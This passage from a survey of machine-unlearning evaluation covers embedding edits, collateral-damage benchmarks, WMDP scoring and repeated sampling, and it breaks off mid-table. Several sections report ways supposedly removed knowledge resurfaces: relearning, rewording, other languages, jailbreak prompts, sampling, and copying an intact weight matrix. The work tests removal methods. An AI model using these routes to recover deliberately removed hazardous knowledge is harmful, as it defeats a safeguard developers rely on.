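4. It subtracts those features from the embeddings of the concept's tokens:

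$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, z_i is a feature, Y_{i,t} is its strength in that token, and F is the set of features to remove. The edit changes at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama.

At δ = 1, EMBER subtracts exactly the concept component it found. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200, and forgetting increased quickly up to a δ of about 50. At δ = 50, the edit subtracts fifty times that component, which may do more to make a word unreadable than to remove its link to the concept.

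That makes the two controls, which change the same tokens as EMBER, especially useful. Noise injection adds a random vector to each token's embedding, with a size proportional to EMBER's edit for that token. Mean patching replaces each embedding with the average over the whole vocabulary, which erases the token's identity. The results are averages over 18 concepts, with C calculated as for PISCES.

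| Model | Edit | Concept, multiple choice | C | Concept, free answers | C | Similar topics, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 73.3% | 0 | 52.3% | 0 | 89.2% |
| Gemma | EMBER | 49.4% | 0.49 | 25.3% | 0.52 | 86.4% |
| Gemma | Noise | 62.2% | 0.23 | 30.7% | 0.41 | 87.6% |
| Gemma | Mean | 62.8% | 0.22 | 29.6% | 0.43 | 87.6% |
| Llama | None | 84.4% | 0 | 67.1% | 0 | 92.4% |
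| Llama | EMBER | 45.8% | 0.65 | 35.8% | 0.47 | 85.4% |
| Llama | Noise | 76.9% | 0.13 | 47.4% | 0.29 | 90.6% |
| Llama | Mean | 69.6% | 0.25 | 40.9% | 0.39 | 88.4% |

On multiple-choice questions, EMBER exceeds the noise control by 0.52 on Llama and 0.26 on Gemma, so the direction of the edit clearly matters. On free answers, mean patching achieves more than four fifths of EMBER's effect on both models. Most of EMBER's effect on free answers therefore seems to come from making the concept's words hard to read, whichever direction the embeddings move.

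The comparison isn't quite even. Suslik and colleagues tuned the strength of the noise separately, so the chosen edits may differ in size. EMBER lowered Llama's accuracy on similar topics by 7.0 points, compared with 1.8 for noise. Stronger noise might close part of the gap, and comparing the edits at equal accuracy on similar topics would show how much. Both controls use the same tokens as EMBER, so they test the direction of the edit but not the choice of tokens.

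### What EMBER adds after relearning

The most striking results come from combining EMBER with edits to the MLP blocks. One of these edits, CRISP, finds features that are active on concept text and trains the model to suppress them. Another, SNMF, splits MLP activations into features much as EMBER does with embeddings, then removes the concept's directions from the weights. Suslik and colleagues measured multiple-choice accuracy on Llama after further training on text about the concept, again without the test answers:

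| Edit | Accuracy after relearning | With EMBER added |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 70% | 47% |
| CRISP | 76% | 52% |
| SNMF | not given here | 35% |

The 35% is the score after relearning for SNMF and EMBER used together. It is only 6 points above their score before relearning and 10 above chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five seeds on five of the concepts, the combination reached 40.8% after relearning, compared with 52.6% for EMBER alone and 54.2% for SNMF alone, so both parts contribute. RMU and CRISP reached 67.9% and 74.2% in the same test, higher by far more than the variation between seeds.

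The combination also did more damage than EMBER alone. On Llama, it lowered accuracy on similar topics from 92.4% to 76.4% and on MMLU from 65.0% to 60.4%.

Noise and mean patching would be just as informative in the relearning test. Suslik and colleagues used them as controls only for EMBER on its own. Testing the claim about relearning would require combining them with RMU, CRISP or SNMF, then applying the same further training. If scrambling the embedding of "Hogwarts" made relearning equally slow, little of the robustness could be attributed to EMBER's choice of direction. The EMBER study therefore does more than the other language-model studies to test whether a comparable edit would have the same effect, but only for the forgetting before relearning.

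Some of the knowledge may also still be in the weights. EMBER edits tokens from English text, so Suslik and colleagues don't expect it to suppress a concept when someone asks in another language. Gemma normally uses the same matrix to process input tokens and to produce output. EMBER changes only the input copy, because even small changes to the output copy severely damaged the generated text. Anyone with the weights could therefore undo the edit by copying the intact output matrix over the edited one.

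After Suslik and colleagues used SNMF and EMBER to remove Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still answered correctly about Prince Harry. When asked to name the main character in Harry Potter, it requested more context. It could have forgotten the story, or only stopped recognising the name. Questions that describe the story without using any of the edited tokens would help distinguish these possibilities.

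Edited tokens can also disrupt ordinary conversation. After the same combination removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film.

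## Checking what was kept: the Challenger disaster test

Romantic films are related to Valentine's Day but aren't part of it, so if a model edited to forget the holiday can no longer suggest one, the edit has caused collateral damage. Such losses are easy to miss unless the test asks about subjects close to the target. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a test that asks about subjects at graded distances from the target. The paper's main example is the Challenger disaster of January 1986, when a space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

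### How SUITE asks about the disaster and its surroundings

Peleg and colleagues divided the disaster into 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question about each:

- **Direct questions** name the disaster and ask for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- **Reverse questions** give the fact and ask which shuttle it concerns.
- **Indirect questions** leave out the name. For example, one asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model has to identify the event before it can recall the fact.

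Every question has 15 wordings. An edit may use direct and reverse questions for training, but never indirect ones. Different language models wrote the training and test wordings. SUITE counts a fact as forgotten only if no test wording gets the model to give the answer.

This rule makes suppression harder to mistake for forgetting, but it also raises the score of a model that knows nothing. If such a model guessed correctly 5% of the time on each of 15 wordings, and the guesses were independent, it would get at least one right with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Guesses at rewordings of one question tend to agree, so the real probability is lower. The model could still guess correctly, especially on reverse questions, because there were only a few space shuttles to choose from.

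The retain questions come in several groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Nearest facts | In what year did the shuttle Challenger first fly? |
| 15 further tiers | The shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and other space missions |
| Same form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres? |
| Same words | How deep is the Challenger Deep, a trench in the ocean floor? |
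| General knowledge | In what year did Julius Caesar die? |

The edit trains on some of these questions, and the test uses others. Peleg and colleagues also use the five most distant tiers only for testing. The retain score is an average of correct answers, so it isn't on the same scale as the forget score, which takes the worst case over many wordings.

### Edits that looked good on the older test

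An earlier benchmark called LKF asks only direct questions about the target. Peleg and colleagues built a version of it for the Challenger disaster, with retain questions about nearby subjects. Like the original, this version checks retention on the same questions that the edit trained on. They used it to edit a Llama model with three billion weights, then scored the edited models on both tests. All figures are percentages:

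| Method | Facts known, direct questions | Facts known, all questions | Nearby subjects, questions used in the edit | Nearby subjects, new questions | Nearest facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 46.4 | 24.0 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 0 |
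| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 0 |

PDU treats forgetting and retention as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn trains the model to refuse forget questions and to match the original model's output on retain questions. JensUn++ is Peleg and colleagues' improved version of JensUn.

RMU appears successful on direct questions, where its capture fraction C is (92 − 4) / 92 = 0.96, assuming a reference score of zero. On all questions together, C is 0 because each fact was brought out by at least one wording. For NPO, C falls from 0.83 on direct questions to 0.04 on all questions. Reverse questions account for most of the drop for NPO and PDU, but RMU also failed on indirect questions. Direct and indirect questions together brought out 80% of the facts from the RMU model.

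The word "Challenger" seems to have triggered RMU's edit more than the event did. The RMU model failed whenever a question contained "Challenger" with a capital C, but not when the word was in lower case. When asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, it just repeated "Answer". Most of the other edited models also got this question wrong. Across all the same-word questions, the unedited model scored 70%, and every edited model except JensUn++ scored between 42% and 64%.

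The retain columns show why a test needs new questions. NPO raised the score on the nearby questions used in training from 27.7% to 76.5% because the edit taught the model their answers. On new questions about the same subjects, the score fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. With only the training questions, an evaluator would have concluded that the edit improved the model's knowledge of those subjects.

The edits reduced knowledge of the shuttle itself the most. The scores in the last column are all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of 25 questions, so the unedited model probably answered 11 correctly and the edited ones no more than four. The older training data contained no questions of this kind, so it did not train the edits to separate the shuttle from its final flight.

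Peleg and colleagues then repeated the edits with SUITE's training questions, which do make this distinction. The share of facts that NPO's model still revealed fell from 96% to 12%, and PDU's from 92% to 36%. GradDiff's average retain score rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before any edit. RMU's model still revealed every fact.

Part of this gain comes from adding reverse questions to the training, since the test also contains them. None of the edits was trained on indirect questions, and the gains were smaller on direct and indirect questions together. NPO's score fell from 28% to 12%, PDU's from 24% to 20% and RMU's from 80% to 68%. NPO's average retain score didn't improve. But most of the results support Peleg and colleagues' argument that the retain set helps determine what an edit forgets.

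### Why a broad average hides a local loss

If n of a test's N questions concern the damaged subject, and accuracy on them falls by d, overall accuracy falls by only (n/N) × d. Suppose a test of 2,000 questions includes 20 on that subject, and accuracy on those 20 falls from 90% to 40%. The model now answers 8 of them correctly instead of 18, which lowers overall accuracy by 10/2,000, or 0.5 percentage points.

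Such a small drop is hard to distinguish from chance because an edit usually also changes some unrelated answers. If it changes 60 of them, each as likely to become right as wrong, the total will typically move up or down by about √60, or eight answers, which is almost as many as the ten lost on the damaged subject.

Peleg and colleagues removed four topics one after another from the Llama model and from a Ministral model of similar size. The topics were the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They used a sample of 2,000 MMLU questions as the broad test.

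| Model | Method | MMLU | Nearest facts | Gibberish on forget questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 58.0% | 44.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama | GradDiff | 57.2% | 17.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama | NPO | 58.2% | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama | JensUn | 58.9% | 25.3% | 77.2% |
| Llama | PDU | 58.5% | 30.7% | 79.6% |
| Llama | JensUn++ | 57.8% | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Ministral | None | 65.3% | 38.7% | 0.2% |
| Ministral | GradDiff | 65.6% | 12.0% | 94.1% |
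| Ministral | PDU | 67.0% | 18.7% | 58.0% |
| Ministral | JensUn++ | 64.5% | 29.3% | 0.0% |

GradDiff lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by less than one point but cut its score on the nearest facts by more than half. PDU raised Ministral's MMLU score but halved its score on the nearest facts. A developer who chose among the Llama edits by MMLU would have picked JensUn and ranked JensUn++ near the bottom, although JensUn++ kept the most knowledge around the targets.

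JensUn++ also caused the most forgetting in the Llama model, with 3% of the facts retained. Prompts in French and Spanish, role-playing and other jailbreaks didn't raise that figure. But the method trains the model to refuse, so the low figure may reflect suppression. Peleg and colleagues also tuned every method on the Challenger disaster, one of the four test topics.

### Damage falls with distance, but not to zero

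SUITE uses a few hand-chosen topics. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage spreads, using 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten subject areas. They edited a Llama model and a Qwen model separately for each set and compared the perplexity of passages before and after the edit. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose on average 5.2-fold on the forget passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on passages about other subjects. The order was the same for both models and all three methods, though NPO and UNDIAL had much milder effects.

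Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge, so Su and colleagues also gave the Llama models edited by gradient ascent multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget passages, 3.6 on other passages about the same subject and 2.9 on passages about other subjects. If the edit did at least 2.9 points of damage everywhere, almost a third of the drop on the forget passages was general harm, and only about 6.4 points were specific to those passages or their subject.

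An edit takes time to run and test, so it would help to know beforehand which subjects are at risk. Su and colleagues tried to predict a leakage ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on the tested passages}}{\log(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\text{ on the forget passages}}$$

A value of 0 means the edit did not damage the tested passages, and 1 means it damaged them as much as the target. Gradient ascent's averages on Llama correspond to about 0.81 for passages on the same subject and 0.54 for passages on other subjects.

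The prediction doesn't require running the edit. It uses 80 measurements of the two sets of passages, such as their length, variety of words and similarity in meaning. The most informative measurement was the distance between the sets' average positions in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Greater distance predicted less damage. The best predictor for gradient ascent on Llama explained about 71% of the variation in ρ on a subject area left out of the fitting.

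It is less clear how well the method ranks subjects by risk. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In a separate comparison on Llama, the full set of measurements reached only 0.54, and distance alone 0.43. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the prediction is better used to choose which subjects to test than to replace testing.

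### Why the neighbours suffer

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses linear regression to explain why damage concentrates near the target. The model predicts a number, x·θ, from an example's features x and the model's weights θ. Suppose we use gradient ascent to forget one example, with features x_f and correct value y_f.

1. The model's error on that example is r = x_f·θ − y_f. Gradient ascent increases the squared error, so each step of size η changes the weights by 2ηr x_f. The weights therefore move only in the direction of x_f.
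2. The prediction for another example x_q then changes by 2ηr⟨x_q, x_f⟩. The last factor, the inner product, measures how far the two examples overlap. If they have no overlap, the prediction doesn't change.
3. Each step multiplies the error on the forgotten example by k = 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², so later steps push harder. Adding up T steps from an initial error r₀ gives

$$\text{total change in the prediction for }x_q=\frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\,(k^T-1)\,r_0$$

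4. The loss is the squared error, so the damage grows with the square of this change. Retraining without one example out of n hardly alters the original predictions when n is large. The extra loss compared with retraining is therefore

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\,c\,\sigma^2+\text{terms that shrink like }1/n$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c depends on the step size, the number of steps and x_f, but not on x_q. If two retained examples have the same length, and their cosine similarities to the forgotten one are 0.9 and 0.3, the edit does 0.81 / 0.09 = 9 times as much damage to the first as to the second.

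Large networks aren't linear, but the examples they train on also share features. Dolgova and Stich analyse a second simple model in which the edit trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. In the limit, the edited model matches the retrained model's predictions on the retained training examples, but its predictions on new examples that overlap with the forget set can still be wrong. This would explain how an edited model can do well on the retain questions used in training and badly on new ones, as happened with NPO in the Challenger test.

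In their experiment with photographs, they trained a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, deleted half of the training photographs of couches, and retrained a network without them. They compared edits with this retrained network, which is a true reference.

| Method | All retained photos | Retained couches | All test photos | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% | 72.1% | 49.6% |
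| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 32.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 69.6% | 31.0% |
| Local teacher | 99.4% | 97.4% | 70.8% | 43.0% |

Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted examples affected the weights and reverses the effect. Its accuracy on all retained photographs came within 0.3 points of retraining, but it lost a quarter of the couches it should have kept. Couches make up only about 0.5% of the retained photographs, so this loss lowers the average by about 0.13 points. The edit also forgot too little of its target, since the network still recognised 70.6% of the deleted couches, compared with 47.4% after retraining.

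Dolgova and Stich's remedy, the local teacher, is a small network trained on the retained photographs most similar to the deleted ones. They use its predictions as the edit's targets in place of random labels. A control experiment supports the use of similar photographs. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen photographs instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the retrained network's.

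### Varying how much the knowledge overlaps

If shared features cause collateral damage, a model should be easier to edit when the knowledge to be forgotten overlaps less with the knowledge to be kept. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this on six small language models trained on English Wikipedia. The unlearning target was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the training text.

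The training procedure lets biology articles change only a small part of each layer. It switches that part off for a tenth of the other articles, so the model learns to work without it. The six models were trained with this procedure for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. The larger that share was, the further a model's activations for biology were from those for other subjects.

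Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to all six models, without telling the methods how the models had been trained. They compared the damage to retained subjects at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

- With weighted gradient ascent, damage was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the ordinary one.
- With RMU it was also about four times lower, although RMU did very little damage to any of them.
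- With a method that pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set, it was about 1.3 times lower. The error margins overlapped, so this difference is uncertain.

The methods damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than knowledge of distant subjects, as one would expect. None of the methods trained on text from these three fields. Separation reduced the damage in these fields too, though the results for RMU were unclear.

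The experiment kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed, which makes it stronger evidence than a comparison between easy and hard forget sets. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change only the overlap. Their training procedure also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, which could account for some of the benefit.

### Where the concept ends

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give a case where the line between the target and its surroundings is less clear than in the examples so far. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and a user asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon. It isn't obvious whether the edited model should still answer.

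Their benchmark, BLUR, tests a simpler kind of mixture by joining a forget question and an ordinary question in one prompt. After a model was trained with gradient ascent to forget Harry Potter, the overlap between its answers to ordinary questions and the original model's answers was 0.31 when the questions appeared alone and 0.14 when they followed a Potter question. Part of this drop may come from the format, because any model might answer differently when given two questions at once. The unedited model's score on the joined questions would be a fair control, but the published results omit it.

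A second BLUR test replaces a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget text. For example, an algebra question might include the name of a viral enzyme among its options. The correct answer doesn't change, but the replacement lowered the accuracy of the model edited with RMU from 61.0% to 49.7%. The accuracy of the model edited with gradient ascent rose slightly, from 57.8% to 58.5%. RMU's sensitivity to particular words therefore isn't limited to "Challenger".

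Some concepts have both legitimate and harmful uses, and a developer may want to remove only the harmful ones. For example, a developer may want a model to explain how encryption protects files but not how to use it for extortion. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and legitimate texts about 68 such concepts. They trained models on both kinds of text and then used four methods to remove what the models had learned from the harmful texts. A separate language model scored the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the difference between these scores measures how well a model separates harmful uses from legitimate ones.

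Kale and Harris also trained a reference on the legitimate texts alone, so we can calculate C from the harmfulness scores. These are the results for a Llama model with eight billion weights:

| Model | Harmfulness | C | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.65 | 0 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
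| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Reference | 0.05 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent has the highest C and the poorest separation, because it removed most of the legitimate use along with the harmful use. No edit reached more than half of the reference's separation. The results also varied between concepts. On Llama, all four methods separated the uses of encryption well and the uses of automation badly, but on a smaller Qwen model, automation was among the best-separated concepts for three of the four methods. We therefore can't infer much about any one concept from an average over 68.

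GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful text in each pair and GPT-5 wrote the legitimate one, so an edit might separate them partly by style. The paper describes its results both as averages over three seeds and as single runs, which makes small differences between methods hard to judge.

Someone also has to turn the chosen boundary into forget examples. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies this step with a benchmark called CleanSlate. The task is to stop a model from reciting 50 chosen songs or books while preserving its factual knowledge of them and its ability to recite other works. Passages from a song may appear in many documents, including reviews, news articles and computer code. Jha and colleagues found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training collection.

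They compared search tools that look for matching documents with a selector that takes passages directly from the requested works, including passages used in the test. With SimNPO on six models, the search tools reduced the number of passages the models could recite by 21–22% for the requested works and 23–26% for other works. Direct selection reduced it by 99% for the requested works but also by 86% for other works, so by this measure only 13 percentage points of its effect were specific to the request.

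The forget sets in these comparisons weren't matched in size, and larger sets also meant more training steps, so the selectors' results reflect both which passages they chose and how many. The results also depended on the training objective. On three of the models, training on forget sets from one search tool removed 10.5% of the requested passages with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL, but UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages from other works.

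A forget set can also fail to match what the model knows. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that an edit may then leave known facts in place or train on material the model doesn't know. To address this, it builds the forget set from what the model can recall about the target.

### A set of checks, from the target outwards

These experiments suggest six checks for an edit that removes the Challenger disaster:

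| Check | Example | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same-word questions | How deep is the Challenger Deep? | An edit that reacts to a word instead of its meaning |
| Near neighbours | When did the shuttle Challenger first fly? | Loss of facts just outside the target |
| Same field | Which mission first landed people on the Moon? | Damage to spaceflight that a general exam would hide |
| General knowledge | In what year did Julius Caesar die? | Widespread loss of facts |
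| Reasoning | When will two trains meet, given their speeds? | Loss of skills that questions about facts don't test |
| Fluency | What happened to Challenger in 1986? | Gibberish or repetition, which ELM's fluency criterion also targets |

The test should use questions that weren't used in the edit and that the unedited model usually answers correctly. If the model knows only 44% of the nearest facts before the edit, the test can't reveal much damage. Each check should also be scored separately. In CleanSlate, direct selection with SimNPO lowered a Llama model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks by 37.6 points, while its programming score rose by 3.7 points. With UNDIAL and the same forget examples, the reasoning score fell by only 0.4 points.

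A fair control should go through all six checks too, because matching it to the edit on a broad score, as MU95 does, can hide a large difference on facts close to the target. Suppose both keep an MMLU score of 57%, but the edit lowers accuracy on the nearest facts from 44% to 17% and the control lowers it only to 40%. If the edit also has the higher C, it may simply have removed a wider area of knowledge. A control aimed at another subject, such as the Salem witch trials, would show whether the loss of facts about the shuttle is specific to the Challenger edit or results from the procedure in general.

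## When the test offers few answers: multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

SUITE requires a model to produce the answer itself, but most studies of hazardous knowledge use WMDP, where the model only picks one of four options. A model with no knowledge of the subject gets about a quarter of the questions right, and an edit can change which option a model picks without removing its knowledge of the answer.

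### What WMDP measures

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It is a proxy because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write questions about knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop. It has 1,520 questions on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. Some later papers use a smaller version. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for instance, reports about 3,700 questions, and still judges edits by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

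The scoring program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's choice, so no written answer is needed. Li and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

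They also had 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models did about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after the CUT edit. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in for the private ones. But both sets are multiple choice, so the comparison doesn't test whether that format is a good way to measure forgetting.

### Correcting for guesses

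Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly among m options on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/m, and solving for s gives

$$s=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/m}{1-1/m}$$

With four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20, so the model answers a fifth of the questions without guessing. The table applies this correction to Li and colleagues' results for CUT. C uses the chance floor of 25% as the reference score.

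| Model | Subject | Accuracy, before and after | Corrected, before and after | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | Biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | Computer security | 42.9% → 24.9% | 0.24 → 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | Biology | 76.3% → 30.9% | 0.68 → 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | Computer security | 45.8% → 29.2% | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.80 |

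The correction shows that neither model knew much of the computer security material before the edit, so the edit had little to remove. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that could rule out two wrong options on every question and guessed between the rest would score about 50%, or 0.33 after correction, without being sure of any answer.

Guessing is also noisy. The standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy on n questions is

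$$\sqrt{\frac{(1/m)(1-1/m)}{n}}$$

On 100 questions with four options, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 4.3 percentage points, so a guesser scores between roughly 17% and 33% in 95% of tests. An edited model that scores 32% may know nothing, and one that scores 20% hasn't necessarily forgotten more. On all 1,520 biology questions the range narrows to about 23% to 27%, so Zephyr's 29.3% is slightly but clearly above guessing. These ranges account for luck in guessing but not for differences between repeated runs of an edit.

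The chance floor of 25% may not be the right target. Researchers often edit models using a collection of documents released with WMDP, assuming the hazardous knowledge came from them. *SHRED* (2026) reports a simple check of this assumption, a search of the documents for any long word from each correct answer. The search found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Shared words are a crude sign of shared knowledge, but a model trained without these documents would probably still score above chance. If such a model scored 35% on computer security, CUT's C on Zephyr would be 2.3 instead of 1.0. A developer who wants to remove the hazardous knowledge, whatever its source, can reasonably keep the chance floor as the target.

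### Why a score can be too low

If a model gets only 10 of 100 four-option questions right, guessing is a poor explanation, because random guessing produces a score that low only about once in 7,000 tests. To pick wrong options so reliably, the model must have some information about which options are right. Someone could use that information by discarding the model's choice and guessing among the other three options, which would make them right 30% of the time instead of 25%.

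A model can score below chance without having retained the knowledge. A damaged model may answer D to every question, and it will score 10% if D is correct for 10 of 100 questions. The test may also let the model decline to answer and count this as an error. A below-chance score is therefore good evidence of retained knowledge only if the model had to choose an answer and the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters.

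### Two opposite errors

Even a score in the normal range can mislead, because the program records only which letter the model rated most probable. If the original model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.60, for example, the program marks the answer correct but doesn't record the 0.60.

One edit lowers the probability of the correct letter to 0.001 and leaves the three wrong letters at 0.0005 each. More than 99% of the probability now goes to other tokens, perhaps the start of an apology or of gibberish. The program compares only the four letters, so it still marks the answer correct. Someone using the model would see the correct letter about once in a thousand tries, but the test shows no change. The result is still informative, because if the correct letter keeps its small lead on question after question, the model still holds the knowledge and the edit has only suppressed it.

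Another edit lowers the probability only to 0.20, while one of the wrong letters rises to 0.25. The program now marks the answer wrong. But if someone samples ten answers, the probability of seeing the correct one at least once is

$$1-(1-0.20)^{10}\approx0.89$$

The second model gives the correct letter 200 times as often as the first, yet the test credits only the first with knowing it.

### What changes when models have to write

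Fan, Wang and colleagues compared multiple-choice and written answers in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027, first appeared in October 2025). They used twelve methods to remove WMDP's biology knowledge from a Llama model with eight billion weights, then asked the questions in both forms. They had a separate language model check whether each written reply implied the correct answer. The table gives the results for eight of the methods. TAR is RMU with extra training against later tampering, DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the answer, and IDK+AP trains it to refuse questions about the material to be forgotten and answer the others.

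| Method | Written replies that imply the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| SimNPO | 0% |
| TAR | 0% |
| NPO | 2% |
| GradDiff | 3% |
| IDK+AP | 7% |
| RMU | 16% |
| DPO | 24% |
| ELM | 38% |

NPO and RMU are nearly tied on multiple-choice accuracy at 28% and 27%, both close to chance, but NPO seems far better when judged by written answers. The refusal methods were the weakest group on multiple choice, but their written results vary widely. Fan and colleagues describe DPO as the best of this group on written answers, which contradicts their own figures for IDK+AP. DPO's advantage is instead that it left the model about as good as before at arithmetic and following instructions.

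A low written score has the same weakness as a low multiple-choice score, since a model that writes gibberish never implies the correct answer. In one example, both NPO and RMU changed the model's choice from B to D. When the model had to write, the NPO version repeated a meaningless string and the RMU version produced an irrelevant phrase. Fan and colleagues therefore also tested what the models could still do. They repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, where the contrast is clearest:

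| Test | Form | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP | Written | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 51% | 53% |
| GSM8K, word problems in arithmetic | Written | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval, following instructions | Written | 14% | 45% |

The NPO model couldn't solve any of the arithmetic problems in writing, although the edits look equivalent in the multiple-choice rows. On Llama, NPO's lower MMLU score was some sign of this problem (46%, compared with 60% for RMU).

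The strengths that the models assigned to the letters suggest why. NPO had pushed all four letters down to similar low values, far below those of the tokens in its malformed output. Its wrong choices came from this general collapse. RMU had left the letters closer to their original strengths but changed their ranking, as in the second worked example.

Fan and colleagues then ranked the methods on forgetting and on usefulness, each in both forms, and averaged the four ranks. RMU came first. When they varied the settings, SimNPO lowered the forget scores faster than RMU but lost more usefulness. An average of ranks ignores how large the differences are. It also counts the lowest forget score as best, although without a reference model nobody knows whether 0% is closer to real ignorance than 16%.

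Other evidence also suggests that multiple choice can hide damage to retained knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that edits did the most damage on retain questions when the model had to fill in a blank, and the least when the questions were multiple choice. On forget questions, error rates were higher for true-or-false questions than for multiple choice, which the paper interprets as stronger forgetting. But raw error rates aren't comparable across these formats, because random guessing gives an average error rate of 50% on true-or-false questions and 75% on questions with four options.

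But multiple-choice questions can be a stricter test than written answers. Models edited with PISCES could still pick many answers from a list that they no longer gave in their own words. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that if a verdict changes with the test format, it may reflect the format and reveal little about the unlearning.

### What repeated sampling reveals

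Most tests of written answers use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so always gives the same reply. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what this can bring out. Their score, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and a right one has probability p, then

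$$\text{leak@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

To estimate the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, they sample n = 200 answers to each question and count the c correct ones. The share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one is $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so the estimate for each question is 1 minus this share. They then average the estimates over the questions. This wastes less data than drawing a single group of k answers and keeping the best.

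An edited model can leak an answer after sampling a single unlikely token, because the rest of the answer then becomes likely. In a test on news articles, one model was supposed to have forgotten that a driving test costs £45.50. In the few samples that leaked the price, the average probability was 0.18 for the first digit and 0.86 for the last.

The main results come from a small Llama model trained on TOFU's invented authors, with 400 forget questions. Because TOFU has a true reference, we can calculate C for one answer and for 128:

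| Model | Leak, 1 answer | Leak, 8 answers | Leak, 128 answers | C, 1 answer | C, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0 | 0 |
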